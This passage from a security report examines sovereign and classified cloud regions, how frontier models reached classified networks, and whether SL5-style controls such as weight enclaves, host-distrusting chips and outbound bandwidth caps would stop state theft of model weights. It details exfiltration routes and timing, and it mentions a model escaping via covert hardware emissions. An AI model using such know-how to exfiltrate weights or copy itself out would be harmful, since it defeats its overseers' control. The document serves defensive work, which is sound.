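Delos Cloud offers Microsoft Azure and Office 365 to German public bodies. european.cloud's *Delos Cloud* describes it as physically separate from Microsoft, with the BSI monitoring the technical data that flows out. It can also keep working without software updates in a crisis. Locking out Microsoft keeps the cloud under German control, but makes it easier to break into as attackers discover unpatched flaws. A laboratory storing model weights there would have to decide whether the supplier's access or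 the unpatched flaws posed the greater danger.

Orange, one of Bleu's owners, seems to distinguish between sensitive and very sensitive work. Its corporate services arm, Orange Business, is moving 70% of its own IT infrastructure to Bleu. But it will use Bleu for less sensitive work and keep critical data in Cloud Avenue, a service it runs itself, according to Converge Digest.

### France's SecNumCloud qualification

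France has the strictest of these rules on foreign control. Orange explains that the French state's cloud doctrine requires a "cloud de confiance" (trusted cloud) to hold SecNumCloud 3.2, a qualification from the national cybersecurity agency ANSSI. SecNumCloud is for sensitive data and is separate from approval to hold classified defense information.

The qualification combines technical security requirements with rules on ownership and location:

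- The provider must have its headquarters in the EU, keep customers' data there and administer the service from there.
- No single company from outside the EU may hold more than 24% of the provider's capital or voting rights, and all such companies together may hold no more than 39%.
- A supplier from outside the EU must have no technical means of obtaining customers' data, and the provider must be able to run the service without it.

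AWS's sovereign cloud could not qualify, because Amazon owns all of it. The ownership limits also explain why Microsoft and Google work through French partners.

SecNumCloud qualification has four milestones: ANSSI accepts the application, approves an evaluation plan, reviews the evaluators' results and makes its decision. S3NS passed the last milestone on December 17, 2025, after meeting hundreds of requirements. The approval covered more than twenty services. In Thales' *S3NS receives SecNumCloud qualification*, S3NS's technical director called the time it took a record. If the directory is right that Thales created S3NS in 2022, the company qualified between three and almost four years after its creation.

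Bleu has waited at least two years for qualification. Orange Business dates the company's creation to January 2024, after the European Commission cleared the venture in 2023. Bleu then reached Milestone 1, and ActuIA's *Orange Business obtains SecNumCloud security visa for its Cloud Avenue SecNum offering* gave the first half of 2026 as the expected date of qualification. It is unclear whether Bleu qualified then. Orange Business had already obtained qualification for its own service by that time, so at least one of Bleu's owners knew what ANSSI would require.

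Germany's C5 catalog covers technical security but not immunity from the US CLOUD Act (cloudmagazin, 2026). In April 2026 the BSI published a second catalog, C3A, which covers questions such as who controls the provider and whether the service can continue without outside support. C3A is not binding, and customers choose which of its criteria to apply, according to arc42's *C3A*.

### Secret clouds in Australia and Britain

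Australia announced its Top Secret Cloud on July 4, 2024. Breaking Defense (2024) reported that the Australian Signals Directorate, the country's signals intelligence agency, plans to spend more than A$2 billion (about US$1.3 billion) on it over a decade. Ten intelligence agencies will share information through it. IBTimes Australia's *Australia Inks AU$2 Billion-Deal With Amazon To Build Top Secret Cloud* says the government has chosen three sites for the data centers and will keep their locations secret.

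The government has published little about who will hold the encryption keys, how updates will be delivered or what clearances AWS's staff will need. Brookes, in *AWS to build govt's $2bn Top Secret cloud*, expects the agencies to start using the cloud in 2027, while IBTimes Australia puts its completion at the end of the decade. Both could be right if the cloud opens in stages.

Britain's defense ministry signed a £400 million agreement with Google Cloud in September 2025. The agreement is meant to modernize how Britain shares classified information with the United States, according to Government Transformation's *MOD strikes £400m Google Cloud deal to strengthen defence and data security*. Google will build the system on the air-gapped version of Google Distributed Cloud (Google Cloud, 2025), the product family that American officials approved for Top Secret work in 2024. Australia's Department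 of Defence signed a separate agreement with Google in December 2025, also for an air-gapped cloud (Australian Department of Defence, 2025). Britain's intelligence agencies have said very little publicly about their own cloud arrangements.

The Australian and British governments trust an American company with their secrets. This is easier for them than it would be for France because they already share their most sensitive intelligence with the United States, so they worry less about US legal authority over the company than about Chinese or Russian spies.

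### What legal control leaves out

Rules about shareholders do not stop a spy who recruits a technician, steals a password or corrupts an update. Rules about staff help a little more, because European police can arrest an employee who lives in the EU. But AWS's published staffing rules for its sovereign cloud cover residence and citizenship and do not mention government security clearances. Attackers can also try to reach the cloud over the same ordinary networks that customers use.

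Even the legal protection is disputed. AWS remains subject to American law, and critics quoted by InfoQ (2026) asked what would stop the US government from ordering it to disable the European cloud remotely. They also asked whether code written in the United States could contain backdoors. According to Computer Weekly's *AWS European Sovereign Cloud*, AWS's chief executive declined to discuss hypothetical conflicts at the launch, but the company pointed to its European staff, the region's separation and its encryption.

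AWS says that under the CLOUD Act, American authorities need a court's approval and evidence of a specific crime, and that it can't hand over content it has no means of reading. It also says that since it began counting in 2020, it has never disclosed to the US government any business or government customer's content stored outside the United States. That record is reassuring about ordinary criminal investigations, but it is little guide to what would happen in a serious dispute between the US and a European government, the case many buyers of sovereign clouds have in mind.

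CISPE, an association of cloud providers in Europe, argues that even the BSI's new C3A criteria fail to protect customers from American law and cement their dependence on large technology companies (heise online's *Criticism of BSI framework*). Many European providers compete with those companies and would gain from stricter rules. Still, S3NS says its cloud meets the strictest French and European requirements for protection against foreign laws, which is more than AWS can claim (Thales' *S3NS announces SecNumCloud qualification for PREMI3NS, its trusted cloud offering*).

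French ownership doesn't remove the dependence on American software. Abilian, a software company that has scored sovereign clouds, judges that Bleu relies on Microsoft for its core programs and updates, though it has low confidence in its score for Bleu. It thinks S3NS could run for a time on a licensed copy of Google's software. All of these clouds also need AI chips, which mostly come from American designers. If Washington restricted exports, installed chips would keep working, but the operator could not replace or add to them, and a cloud for frontier models would fall behind within a few years.

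The law may also change during construction. In June 2026 the European Commission proposed a Cloud and AI Development Act with four levels of sovereignty for sensitive government work. Tech Times' *EU Tech Sovereignty Laws Target Amazon, Microsoft, Google Cloud* (2026) argues that American providers can't legally meet the proposal's standards because of the CLOUD Act. If that is true of the final law, a laboratory that chose AWS's European cloud to serve governments could lose some of those customers even if its security hadn't changed.

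### Frontier models in sovereign clouds

The clearest plan to put a closed frontier model in one of these clouds is OpenAI for Germany. SAP and OpenAI intend to offer OpenAI's technology to German public bodies through Delos Cloud. TechRadar's *Germany is getting its own sovereign version of OpenAI* gave 2026 as the launch date and said SAP would add AI chips to meet demand. It is unclear whether the service has opened or who will control the weights.

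The answer depends on where the model runs. If it runs on Delos's own chips, the SAP subsidiary's staff will administer the machines that hold the weights, making them possible insider threats to OpenAI. If Delos only forwards questions to a model elsewhere, OpenAI has no extra copy of the weights to guard, but German agencies lose the service when the connection fails. The first arrangement seems more likely, since SAP says it will host the service on Delos Cloud.

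AWS and S3NS have taken steps toward similar cases. AWS's European cloud opened with Amazon Bedrock, a service that offers models from several developers. Thales planned to add Vertex AI, Google's equivalent, to S3NS from the third quarter of 2026. The availability of either service does not by itself show that a particular closed model runs in that cloud, because both services offer many kinds of models and a sovereign region often starts with a smaller selection.

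The government wants a model that keeps working if the laboratory or Washington withdraws it, while the laboratory wants to be able to withdraw the model, particularly if it suspects a theft. S3NS's licensed copy of Google's software favors the customer. The same arrangement for a model would give the operator a working copy of the weights. A laboratory could instead lock the weights with keys that it renews every few weeks, but this would give the laboratory the kind of kill switch that the BSI wants to exclude.

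### How long these clouds took

| Cloud | Public start | Opening or approval | Interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| AWS European Sovereign Cloud | Announcement, October 2023 | Opened January 15, 2026 | About 27 months |
| S3NS | Company created, 2022 | SecNumCloud, December 17, 2025 | 3 to almost 4 years |
| Bleu | Company created, January 2024 | SecNumCloud expected in the first half of 2026 | At least 2 years |
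| Delos Cloud | Contracts with Microsoft, September 2024 | On offer through a partner by June 30, 2026 | At most 21 months |
| Australia's Top Secret Cloud | Announcement, July 4, 2024 | 2027 at the earliest | At least 30 months |

These intervals are no shorter than most of the American ones, although four of the five clouds are not meant for classified data. AWS already had classified regions in the United States and several ordinary regions in Europe when Amazon (2023) announced the sovereign cloud. It still took 27 months to open the cloud officially, though the first customers got access about six weeks earlier. Accreditation for classified data can't explain the wait. A laboratory that accredited its own building would avoid government accreditation but would still have to construct the site, hire staff and isolate its software from outside systems.

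A laboratory guarding one model needs only a few programs, so it would not have to repeat some of AWS's work, such as the separate billing, domain names and dozens of services that a public cloud needs for its customers. The French cases are less encouraging for a laboratory that hopes to hand its software to a local operator, because the operator has to learn to run another company's system and then explain it to ANSSI.

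The table leaves out much of the preparation. Delos Cloud (2024) described its contracts with Microsoft and Arvato Systems as a further milestone, so work had begun before the 21 months in the table. Delos planned to offer the first services for evaluation in the first half of 2025. They were on sale a year later, but that does not prove that agencies were using them for real work. In Australia, a rival of AWS withdrew from the competition for the Top Secret Cloud in 2022, two years before the announcement, so the government was already looking for a supplier by then. Even an opening in 2027 would come more than four years after the search began.

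A second region built to an existing design should take less time than the first. Thales is building a German region with the same technology and operating model as S3NS, and expects to open it fully by the end of 2026, Aviation & Defence Universe reported. Customers could already try the region when Thales announced it, so we can't tell from the announcement date how long construction took. The air-gapped systems that Britain and Australia have ordered from Google might be even faster to build, because the product is already approved in the United States. Neither government appears to have published an opening date.

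## How have frontier models reached classified networks so far?

In the public cases, companies have brought frontier models to classified networks by copying finished models onto existing machines, without having to build a cloud region first. Los Alamos National Laboratory went from an agreement to classified use in about seven months, and Microsoft spent about 18 months on its project. Other deployments may still be secret. Companies and agencies seldom announce when officials authorized a particular model, so the wait for approval is hard to measure.

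| Deployment | Model released | Agreement or start of work | Weights moved | Authorization | Classified use |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 in Microsoft's Top Secret cloud | March 2023 | Work began around November 2022 | By May 2024 | Date unclear | From May 2024 at the earliest |
| Claude through Palantir and AWS | March to June 2024 | Announced November 2024 | Date unclear | Date unclear | From 2024 |
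| o3 at Los Alamos | April 2025 | January 2025 | May 2025 | Date unclear | By August 2025 |
| ChatGPT as a replacement for Claude | Version not public | Contract, July 2025 | Date unclear | Date unclear | By September 2026 |

### GPT-4 in Microsoft's Top Secret cloud

In May 2024 Microsoft said it had put a model based on OpenAI's GPT-4 into an air-gapped cloud for American intelligence agencies. A senior executive said no major language model had run fully separated from the internet before, according to a Bloomberg report carried by Fortune (2024). McKay's *Microsoft Deploys Secure, Air-Gapped GPT-4 AI Model for US Intelligence Agencies* reports that the company spent 18 months on the project, which included overhauling an existing AI supercomputer in Iowa.

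Microsoft must therefore have started around November 2022, four months before OpenAI released GPT-4. Its Top Secret regions had been open since August 2021, so it already had approved buildings and cleared staff. It probably lacked enough AI chips, since few government customers needed them in 2021. A laboratory that finds space in an accredited region may still have to wait for suitable hardware.

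It is unclear whether the Iowa machine became part of the Top Secret cloud. If it did, Microsoft converted existing infrastructure for classified use, which in an office can cost the tenant more than rebuilding. The Stack linked the launch to Microsoft's 2023 promise to preview OpenAI's models for government agencies in the first quarter of 2024. The launch came about five weeks after that quarter ended, but the promise may have covered only Microsoft's unclassified government cloud.

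Microsoft runs the machines, so its cleared administrators are the people most likely to be able to access the weights. Intelligence officers send questions over a government-only network. OpenAI's staff have no obvious need to access this copy of the model, since it exists to serve users.

### Claude through Palantir

Anthropic was the first frontier model developer to offer its models for classified work, according to TVN24's *Problemy Pentagonu z AI*, a Polish report based on one by the BBC. Microsoft had already offered GPT-4 to the agencies, but OpenAI, which developed it, had not. In November 2024, Anthropic, AWS and the data-analysis company Palantir announced that American defense and intelligence agencies could use Claude, Anthropic's model, in Palantir's IL6 environment on AWS.

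TechSpot reported that Claude reached classified users largely through Palantir's Maven Smart System. Maven is the Pentagon's main tool for sorting intelligence, and analysts use it to go through satellite images and drone footage. The BBC's sources said Maven then passed data to Claude and other models, which helped identify possible targets and write one-page reports for commanders.

This arrangement involves more organizations than Microsoft's. Anthropic made the model, Palantir ran the application, and AWS supplied the machines. AWS's administrators could probably reach the weights, and Palantir's engineers might have been able to as well, depending on how the companies divided the work. The arrangement did get Claude to users, but a laboratory in Anthropic's position has to trust the cleared staff of both companies.

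### o3 at Los Alamos

The fullest public timeline comes from Los Alamos, the nuclear weapons laboratory in New Mexico:

- On April 15, 2024, the laboratory inaugurated a supercomputer called Venado, according to Los Alamos National Laboratory's *Venado installation opens the door for AI applications at Los Alamos* (2024).
- On January 30, 2025, Los Alamos National Laboratory announced an agreement to install one of OpenAI's reasoning models on Venado. OpenAI said it would work with Microsoft and deploy "o1 or another o-series model".
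- In April 2025, OpenAI released o3.
- In May 2025, an OpenAI representative brought the weights of o3 to Los Alamos in locked metal briefcases, with armed guards. The account comes from Vox's *What happened when they installed ChatGPT on a nuclear supercomputer*.
- By August 28, 2025, Venado was on a classified network and running o3, according to Los Alamos National Laboratory (2025).

The installation itself probably required less than seven months. OpenAI had not yet released o3 when it signed the agreement, and the laboratory had always planned to use Venado for open science before moving it to a secure network. The weights arrived about three months before that move, according to Vox, and researchers first used the model for a wide range of scientific work.

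The government supplied almost everything except the model. Los Alamos already had a guarded site, cleared staff and a computer with AI chips. The laboratory works for the National Nuclear Security Administration, part of the Energy Department, which could presumably authorize the system without another department's approval. A private laboratory would have none of these advantages unless it rented from an organization that had them.

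NNSA (2025) describes Venado as a government computing resource shared by researchers at Los Alamos, Lawrence Livermore and Sandia. Administrators at Los Alamos can therefore presumably reach the weights. According to Engadget's *OpenAI partners with US National Laboratories on research and nuclear weapon safety*, OpenAI researchers with security clearances agreed to review some of the uses and advise on safety. They could do that without controlling the machine. OpenAI therefore depends on its customer to protect this copy of the weights.

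Venado has 2,560 chips that combine an ordinary processor with an AI accelerator. Vox's figure of 3,480 includes another 920 chips that have no accelerator. Venado is large enough to serve a model to scientists at three laboratories, but frontier developers train on clusters of tens of thousands of accelerators or more.

The move to the classified network also cut off some scientific projects that had been using Venado. This was one reason Los Alamos planned two more supercomputers for the summer of 2026, one for weapons research and one for less sensitive science. A company that put its main training cluster behind an air gap would similarly need other machines for everyone who stayed outside.

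### What the Pentagon agreed to in 2026

In July 2025, the Pentagon signed contracts with Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and xAI, each worth up to $200 million, for prototypes of military AI tools. The Intercept sued for the documents and obtained more than 400 pages, many of them heavily redacted. *AI Giants Work Hand-in-Hand With the Pentagon, Contracts Reveal* (Biddle, 2026) reports that the prototypes became the basis for the tools now on classified networks. One of the released contracts covers OpenAI's deployment on such a network, but the government had not yet handed over the equivalent documents for the other three companies.

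On May 1, 2026, the Pentagon announced agreements to put AI on its IL6 and IL7 networks. *Pentagon reaches agreements with 7 leading AI companies* (The Straits Times, 2026) listed SpaceX (the owner of xAI), OpenAI, Google, Nvidia, Reflection, Microsoft and AWS. Three days later, *Pentagon Signs Agreements With 8 Companies for Classified AI Deployment* (Edwards, 2026) reported that Oracle had become the eighth. The agreements allow for "authorized operational use", but each service still needs its own approval before it can go on the networks.

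The eight companies have very different roles. Microsoft, AWS, Google and Oracle already ran classified clouds, so the Pentagon can use existing secure systems instead of building new ones, as TechSpot pointed out. OpenAI and SpaceX supply models and presumably depend on someone else's classified machines. Nvidia offers its open Nemotron models, whose weights anyone can download. Reflection also works on open models but had not released one when it signed. Open weights need protection against tampering but not theft, so these two companies' deployments are poor precedents for keeping a model's weights secret.

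The department reported more than 1.3 million users of GenAI.mil within five months of the platform's launch, but GenAI.mil handles unclassified information, so the figure doesn't measure use on classified networks. There seems to be no similar figure for IL6 or IL7.

According to Edwards, the department agreed with OpenAI in early February 2026 to put ChatGPT on GenAI.mil, an unclassified platform. *DOD poised to move all classified AI workloads off Anthropic by October* (Vincent, 2026) indicates that ChatGPT came online there only around the end of August. So secrecy rules can't explain all of the delay in getting a commercial model onto a military network.

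The clearest evidence of classified use after May comes from Emil Michael, the Pentagon's under secretary for research and engineering. He told reporters in September that Maven's users preferred the newer versions of ChatGPT to Claude and found xAI's Grok faster than either. His account shows that ChatGPT and Grok had reached Maven, but it is weak evidence of their quality because he was promoting his own department's decision. It is unclear how many of the eight agreements had produced a working classified service by late 2026.

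### How long it took to replace Claude

On February 27, 2026, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth gave his department six months to stop using Anthropic's products. Anthropic had refused to let the military use Claude for mass surveillance or fully autonomous weapons, and the department insisted on access for all lawful purposes. The department then designated the company a supply chain risk.

In June the department was still testing models from OpenAI, Google and xAI as replacements, according to Tech Times' *The Pentagon Is Racing to Replace Anthropic's Claude* (2026). On September 10 Michael said that about 90% of the work had moved and that the rest would follow by the end of the month. In early October a spokesperson confirmed that the department "has ceased the use of Anthropic products", according to MeriTalk's *DOD Halts Use of Anthropic AI*. The replacement took a little over seven months,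 about a month longer than Hegseth had allowed.

Accounts of the delay differ. Michael said in September that all the Maven work had moved "months ago". If that means at least two months, Maven changed models within about four and a half months of the order. But Punto Informatico's Italian report *Claude di Anthropic non viene più usato dal Pentagono* attributes the extra month to removing Claude from Maven. Lauren Kahn, a former defense official now at Georgetown University, told the BBC that Claude had been hard to remove quickly because it was deeply integrated with Maven. Both accounts could be true if Maven's main functions switched early and smaller programs connected to it took longer.

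The seven months included almost none of the work that makes a new region slow to build, because the buildings, cleared staff and networks stayed in place and the replacement suppliers had held contracts since 2025. Most of the remaining work was probably testing the new models and adapting software that relied on the old one. Commanders also had a reason to be careful, because Claude was supporting operations in the war with Iran, which began the day after Hegseth's order. A laboratory installing a simple chat service could move faster because less software would depend on it.

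The department's statement covers only stopping use of the model, not erasing its weights, so a thief could still take a copy left on a server or a backup disk. A laboratory that puts a model on a customer's network should agree with the customer in advance who will wipe every copy and how the laboratory can check. The military kept using Claude for seven months during an open dispute with Anthropic. There is no public sign that Anthropic tried to switch the model off, so the episode doesn't show whether it could have.

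The October statement may also have been too broad. In November Michael gave CNBC a narrower denial, saying that the Pentagon was not using Claude for "war activities" or supply chain activities, according to Freedom Bunker's *"Definitely" A Supply Chain Risk* (2026). In May he had described Mythos, Anthropic's model with advanced hacking skills, as a separate national security matter. The BBC's sources said Pentagon staff used Anthropic's tools, including Mythos models, throughout the dispute. Some use outside those areas may therefore have continued.

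The courts have left the ban in place. In August, a federal judge in California ruled for Anthropic on the government's broader restrictions, but an appeals court in Washington voted two to one on September 25 to uphold the Pentagon's designation.

### CoreWeave inside accredited data centers

CoreWeave, a cloud company that rents AI chips to the largest laboratories, announced a partnership with the defense contractor Leidos on July 30, 2026. CoreWeave will put its platform inside SCIF-accredited data centers for intelligence and defense agencies. Leidos will handle accreditation, secure architecture and cyber operations (Constantin, 2026, *CoreWeave & Leidos are building a classified AI cloud for US spies*).

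The partnership could spare CoreWeave from learning the accreditation process from scratch, one of the difficulties late entrants face, and Leidos from designing an AI cloud. Constantin argues that the constraint is clearance rather than chips. That may be true for CoreWeave, which has plenty of chips, but Microsoft's experience suggests that a classified region can also run short of them.

The route would be especially convenient for a laboratory that already trains on CoreWeave, because its engineers would know the software. But the announced customers are government agencies, not laboratories protecting their own models. The service's opening date and number of chips are unclear. The division of work suggests that Leidos's cleared staff would look after the secure facility while CoreWeave's engineers maintained the platform, so a laboratory would need to know which of them could access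 its weights. The same hardware might serve users or support fine-tuning.

### A Secret cloud for contractors

AWS launched a Secret cloud for industry's classified work on June 30, 2026 (Konkel, 2026, *AWS launches Secret Cloud for industry's classified workloads*). IL6 clouds serve only the government, but contractors also keep government secrets, such as the design of an aircraft they are building, on their own systems. Contractors can presumably now rent computing for their classified work instead of running their own secure server rooms.

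Of the American services described here, this one comes closest to letting a company host its own material in a classified cloud, but a contractor's classified work is not simply its private property. Under Executive Order 13526, officials may classify information only if the government owns, controls or produced it, or if someone else produced it for the government. That includes an aircraft design made under a military contract, but normally not a general-purpose model that a laboratory trains for its own business.

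A version of the model fine-tuned on Secret data would probably qualify, because the new weights could reveal some of the data. A cleared laboratory with the right contract might therefore be able to keep that version in AWS's new cloud. It is less clear whether the government would also let the laboratory keep its ordinary, unclassified weights there. The computers could store them, but the government approves such systems for contract work, and officials might not accept a company using one mainly to protect its own weights. Even if they did, the protection is designed for Secret information and falls short of SL5.

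AWS would run the machines. The contractor would presumably control its own software, and perhaps its encryption keys, so it could store a model, serve it to cleared users or fine-tune it. Training a frontier model there would need far more chips than most contractors use.

### Copies and originals

The deployments confirm the impression that frontier models on classified networks are mainly copies for serving users.

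| Deployment | Who runs the machines | Who can probably reach the weights | Kind of hosting |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 in the Top Secret cloud | Microsoft | Microsoft's administrators | Serving users |
| Claude through Maven | AWS, with Palantir running the application | AWS's administrators, perhaps Palantir's engineers | Serving users |
| o3 on Venado | Los Alamos | The laboratory's administrators | Serving users |
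| ChatGPT and Grok through Maven | Unclear | The cloud provider's administrators | Serving users |
| CoreWeave and Leidos | The two companies | Unclear | Not yet known |
| AWS's Secret cloud for industry | AWS | The contractor, perhaps AWS's administrators | The contractor's choice |

Fine-tuning is the most likely exception. Vincent describes the models on GenAI.mil as "government-tuned", but that platform is unclassified, and the companies could have tuned the models beforehand on their own machines. Vox describes Los Alamos's records of more than 1,000 nuclear tests as training data for AI. The laboratory's announcement doesn't mention further training of o3, so Vox may mean smaller models that the laboratory's scientists build themselves. The Pentagon can also adapt Nvidia's open models without anyone's permission. Agencies have good reasons not to disclose fine-tuning on classified data,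 so there may be more of it than the public record suggests.

No company is publicly known to have trained a frontier model from scratch on a classified network, and there is no sign that any laboratory moved its original weights to one. OpenAI and Anthropic kept selling GPT-4, o3 and Claude to the public, which required other copies on ordinary commercial infrastructure.

The models on classified networks have also tended to be older than the best models outside them. OpenAI released GPT-4o six days after the news of Microsoft's air-gapped GPT-4, and it had already released GPT-5 when Los Alamos announced that it was running o3. Someone trying to steal OpenAI's most capable model would therefore have had more reason to target its commercial data centers. The gap may have since narrowed, because Maven's users had newer versions of ChatGPT by September 2026, but Michael did not say which ones.

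## Would an accredited region stop a state from stealing the weights?

A classified region would make it much harder to steal a model's weights, but a state that treated the theft as a top priority might still succeed. Cloud companies designed these regions for ordinary government data, and the regions lack several protections that matter for model weights.

The SL5 draft by Thiergart and colleagues is probably the most detailed public list of those protections. It takes much of its physical security from ICD 705, and they plan to build the full version on IL6. The draft assumes an attacker equivalent to 1,000 people with skills years ahead of published research, working for years with up to $1 billion and state support.

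### What a region already has

The table compares the draft with the published rules for classified regions. A particular region may have stronger protections that its operator keeps secret.

| Protection in the SL5 draft | Secret region (IL6) | Top Secret region | Reason |
|---|---|---|---|
| No links to outside networks | Partly present | Partly present | Both can connect to other government networks |
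| Secure building | Partly present | Present | A Secret region does not necessarily need a SCIF |
| Vetted staff | Present | Present | Government clearances go deeper than private vetting |
| Two-person entry | Absent | Absent | The published rules do not generally require it |
| Approved software only | Partly present | Partly present | The AI chips do not have to check each program's signature |
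| Separate enclave for weights | Absent | Absent | The rules do not treat weights as a special kind of data |
| Cap on outgoing data | Absent | Absent | Cross-domain solutions inspect data but need not limit the total |
| Chips that protect weights from their host computer | Absent | Absent | The rules predate large AI clusters |
| Encrypted links between sites | Present | Present | Government-certified devices are available |
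| Shielding against stray signals | Partly present | Partly present | Rooms may need it, but not every cabinet |
| Hardware checks for tampering | Partly present | Partly present | The checks are not specific to AI chips |
| Screening for poisoned data | Absent | Absent | Ordinary scans look for malicious programs |

An accredited region improves on the draft in a few respects. Thiergart and colleagues acknowledge that the encryption devices the National Security Agency certifies for the government and its contractors meet a higher standard than the commercial devices the draft requires. A region also has access to government red teams, which a private site could not easily replace.

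A laboratory that moved to AWS's Secret Region might start with fewer controls than the draft *SL5 Control Catalog* assumes. The unsigned catalog defines IL6 as FedRAMP High plus further rules for national security systems and classified information, but DISA's list labels the region "IL6 moderate". The catalog's web edition was still version 0.1 when Thiergart and colleagues updated it in June 2026, and they had not yet published their detailed mapping from IL6 to SL5.

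Some of the gaps come from the catalog of controls that both IL6 and the SL5 draft use. The think tank FAI surveyed common security standards, including that catalog, and concluded that they were not designed for AI training. In an ordinary data center, security staff can inspect traffic as it enters and leaves. FAI's *Data Center Security Standards for AI* (2026) reports that most traffic in a training cluster passes between chips inside it, at volumes that may be too high to inspect. An intruder already inside might therefore copy weights from one machine to another unnoticed.

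### Inside a Weight Enclave

Researchers experiment on an air-gapped network that the draft calls the SL5 Network, which may include several data centers and offices. The network contains one or more "Weight Enclaves", which hold the most valuable models and every system that needs direct access to their weights. An intruder who took over a researcher's computer outside the enclaves could query a model but not open its weight files.

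Each enclave must fit in one building, and no network link may connect two enclaves directly. Thiergart and colleagues have not decided how much separation an enclave needs from other machines in the building. It might need the whole building, its own room or only its own racks, and the choice would greatly affect the cost of converting an existing region.

The draft allows only signed programs in an enclave and requires two people, at least one of them a custodian, to approve sensitive commands such as exporting a model. The laboratory can enforce the two-person rule by splitting a cryptographic key between them so that neither can act alone. A spy would then have to recruit two employees or trick one of them.

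Two-person entry is simple for a vault, but a data hall is expensive to staff this way because technicians must enter so often. *AI Data Center Security Analysis*, a NIST draft by Guo and Tomlinson (2026), reports that hardware in large AI data centers fails daily and sometimes hourly. Under the SL5 rules, when a supplier's technician comes to replace a part, a custodian must escort them the whole time and staff must log everything they do. A laboratory with a large cluster would need enough custodians to do this around the clock.

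### Chips that do not trust their host

An AI chip normally works under the control of a host, the ordinary computer that loads its programs and data. An administrator or intruder who controls the host can often read what is in the chip's memory, including the weights. Thiergart and colleagues want chips that keep the weights secret even then:

1. When the chip starts, it checks its own built-in software against keys that the manufacturer put in the hardware. It rejects unsigned software even if the host orders it to accept it.
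2. The chip proves its identity and its state to whoever is sending the weights. This step is called attestation.
3. The weights arrive encrypted. The chip shuts the host out of the relevant memory before decrypting them.
4. Chips that work together encrypt everything they send to each other.
5. The chip encrypts any results again before it lets the host back in.

The first step matters because attackers can also get in below the operating system. Most servers contain a small extra processor that lets administrators restart and repair them remotely. Guo and Tomlinson warn that an intruder who controls this processor can change the server's basic software in ways that can survive a complete reinstallation. Moving servers into a guarded building makes this weakness harder to reach but does not remove it.

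The supply-chain rules cover attacks on the chips before delivery. The laboratory must test a sample of the chips to confirm that they shut out the host and reject unsigned software. Other checks include X-rays and electrical tests. Chip makers must also protect against tampering during design and manufacturing, because a backdoor in the silicon could bypass every other protection. Testing a sample could easily miss a backdoor that an attacker put in only a few chips.

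Current chips do not meet these requirements. The security of Nvidia's Blackwell chips still depends partly on the host, because they use a protected part of its processor to isolate their memory and verify code. Commercial chip makers also exclude physical attacks from what they promise to stop. A region's guards and clearances partly make up for this, but the technicians who maintain the machines have the physical access needed for such attacks.

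Current systems also do not prevent what Thiergart and colleagues call composition attacks. A hostile host could have the chip run a series of permitted operations that may each be harmless but that together send the weights out unencrypted. The chip could refuse any sequence the laboratory had not approved. Or engineers could combine small operations into larger blocks and check that no combination of blocks leaks data. It is unclear whether either method is practical for real training.

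Encrypted weights are only as safe as their keys. The security company OPAQUE has released a standard for keeping weights encrypted until a machine proves that it meets the laboratory's conditions. But Help Net Security's *A new open standard locks AI weights to approved hardware* (2026) points out that a valid signature on that proof cannot show whether an attacker has extracted the signing key from the chip. Researchers have documented physical attacks on such chips.

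Experts regard better hardware as urgent. *AI Security Priorities* (Gekker, Steratore and colleagues, 2026) drew on the views of more than 20 leaders and specialists to rank the most important work in AI security. It ranked protected computing of this kind fourth and a tamper-proof hardware module for weights eighth. A laboratory moving into a region today could not simply buy the missing protection.

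### How long the weights would take to leave

The draft's last defense is a hardware limit on how fast data can leave an enclave. It is meant to work even if an attacker has defeated every other defense without being noticed.

A model with one trillion parameters, stored at one byte each, is 8 trillion bits. Copying it out would take about 93 days at one megabit per second, or about 2.2 hours at one gigabit per second. The next table also shows how much text each link could carry, at four bytes per token.

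| Speed of the link | Time for the model to leave | Text the link can carry |
|---|---|---|
| 1 megabit per second | 93 days | 31,000 tokens per second |
| 10 megabits per second | 9.3 days | 310,000 tokens per second |
| 100 megabits per second | 22 hours | 3.1 million tokens per second |
| 1 gigabit per second | 2.2 hours | 31 million tokens per second |
| 40 gigabits per second | 3 minutes 20 seconds | 1.25 billion tokens per second |

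The last row is the minimum network capacity that the Pentagon's main cloud contract requires on each continent. Those links lead to military networks, not the internet, but the comparison shows that military customers want a cloud to move a lot of data quickly. A laboratory in a classified region would have to put its weights behind a separate, much slower link.

A link of one megabit per second can serve about 600 people at once if each reads 50 tokens per second. But the draft is mainly for laboratories where AI systems do much of the research, and thousands of automated researchers would produce far more text than the link could carry. Thiergart and colleagues suggest removing the model's hidden reasoning from its answers before they leave the enclave, or sending out only a research plan and letting a weaker model outside write the code.

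They do not set a number for the cap, because the right one depends on the model's size and the attacker. A laboratory can't rely on the 93 days alone. If a thief could compress the model to half its size without much loss, the theft would take 46 days. If ten enclaves held the same model, a thief who had broken into all ten could take a tenth from each and finish in about nine days. But a thief who used only a tenth of one link to avoid attention would need about two and a half years, and the model would probably be obsolete by then. The thief would also still have to get the data out of the outer air-gapped network.

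All of this depends on the weights being much larger than the outputs that have to leave. Thiergart and colleagues say laboratories need other controls if this changes, for instance because smaller models become just as valuable.

### What the cap does not stop

A cap on a cable does not stop a thief from copying the weights to a memory card. A card the size of a fingernail can now hold a terabyte and, at 100 megabytes per second, would fill in less than three hours. The draft's rules also require anything too large for the capped link to travel on encrypted disks. Someone who stole both a disk and its key would have the complete model.

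The cap also does not prevent distillation, in which a rival trains its own model on the hosted model's answers. Over 93 days, the one-megabit link could carry 250 billion tokens, probably enough to train a useful imitation. The imitation would usually be weaker than the original, but making it does not require breaking into the enclave. Guo and Tomlinson want data centers to detect distillation by monitoring how people use the model.

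The cap protects research methods even less. A ten-page description of a training method is about 30 kilobytes and would cross the one-megabit-per-second link in a quarter of a second. RAND counted 44 ways to attack such insights and wrote a separate set of security levels for them.

The model itself may try to escape. Thiergart and colleagues list this as a threat, and they want shielded cabinets partly because an advanced model might send hidden signals by varying the radio waves its hardware emits. The cap would slow a model copying itself just as it would slow a spy, but version 0.1 has no measures aimed specifically at models that work against their owners.

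### Distant sites and poisoned data

The draft also leaves problems outside the enclave unsolved. The doubts it raises about long-distance links matter more as companies build more of them. Guo and Tomlinson describe how Microsoft connects data centers in different places with dedicated fiber-optic cables so that they can train a model together almost in real time. If each data center held an enclave, they could not exchange data that fast under the SL5 rules. The draft speculatively suggests exchanging training updates once a day on disks, which would rule out most current training methods.

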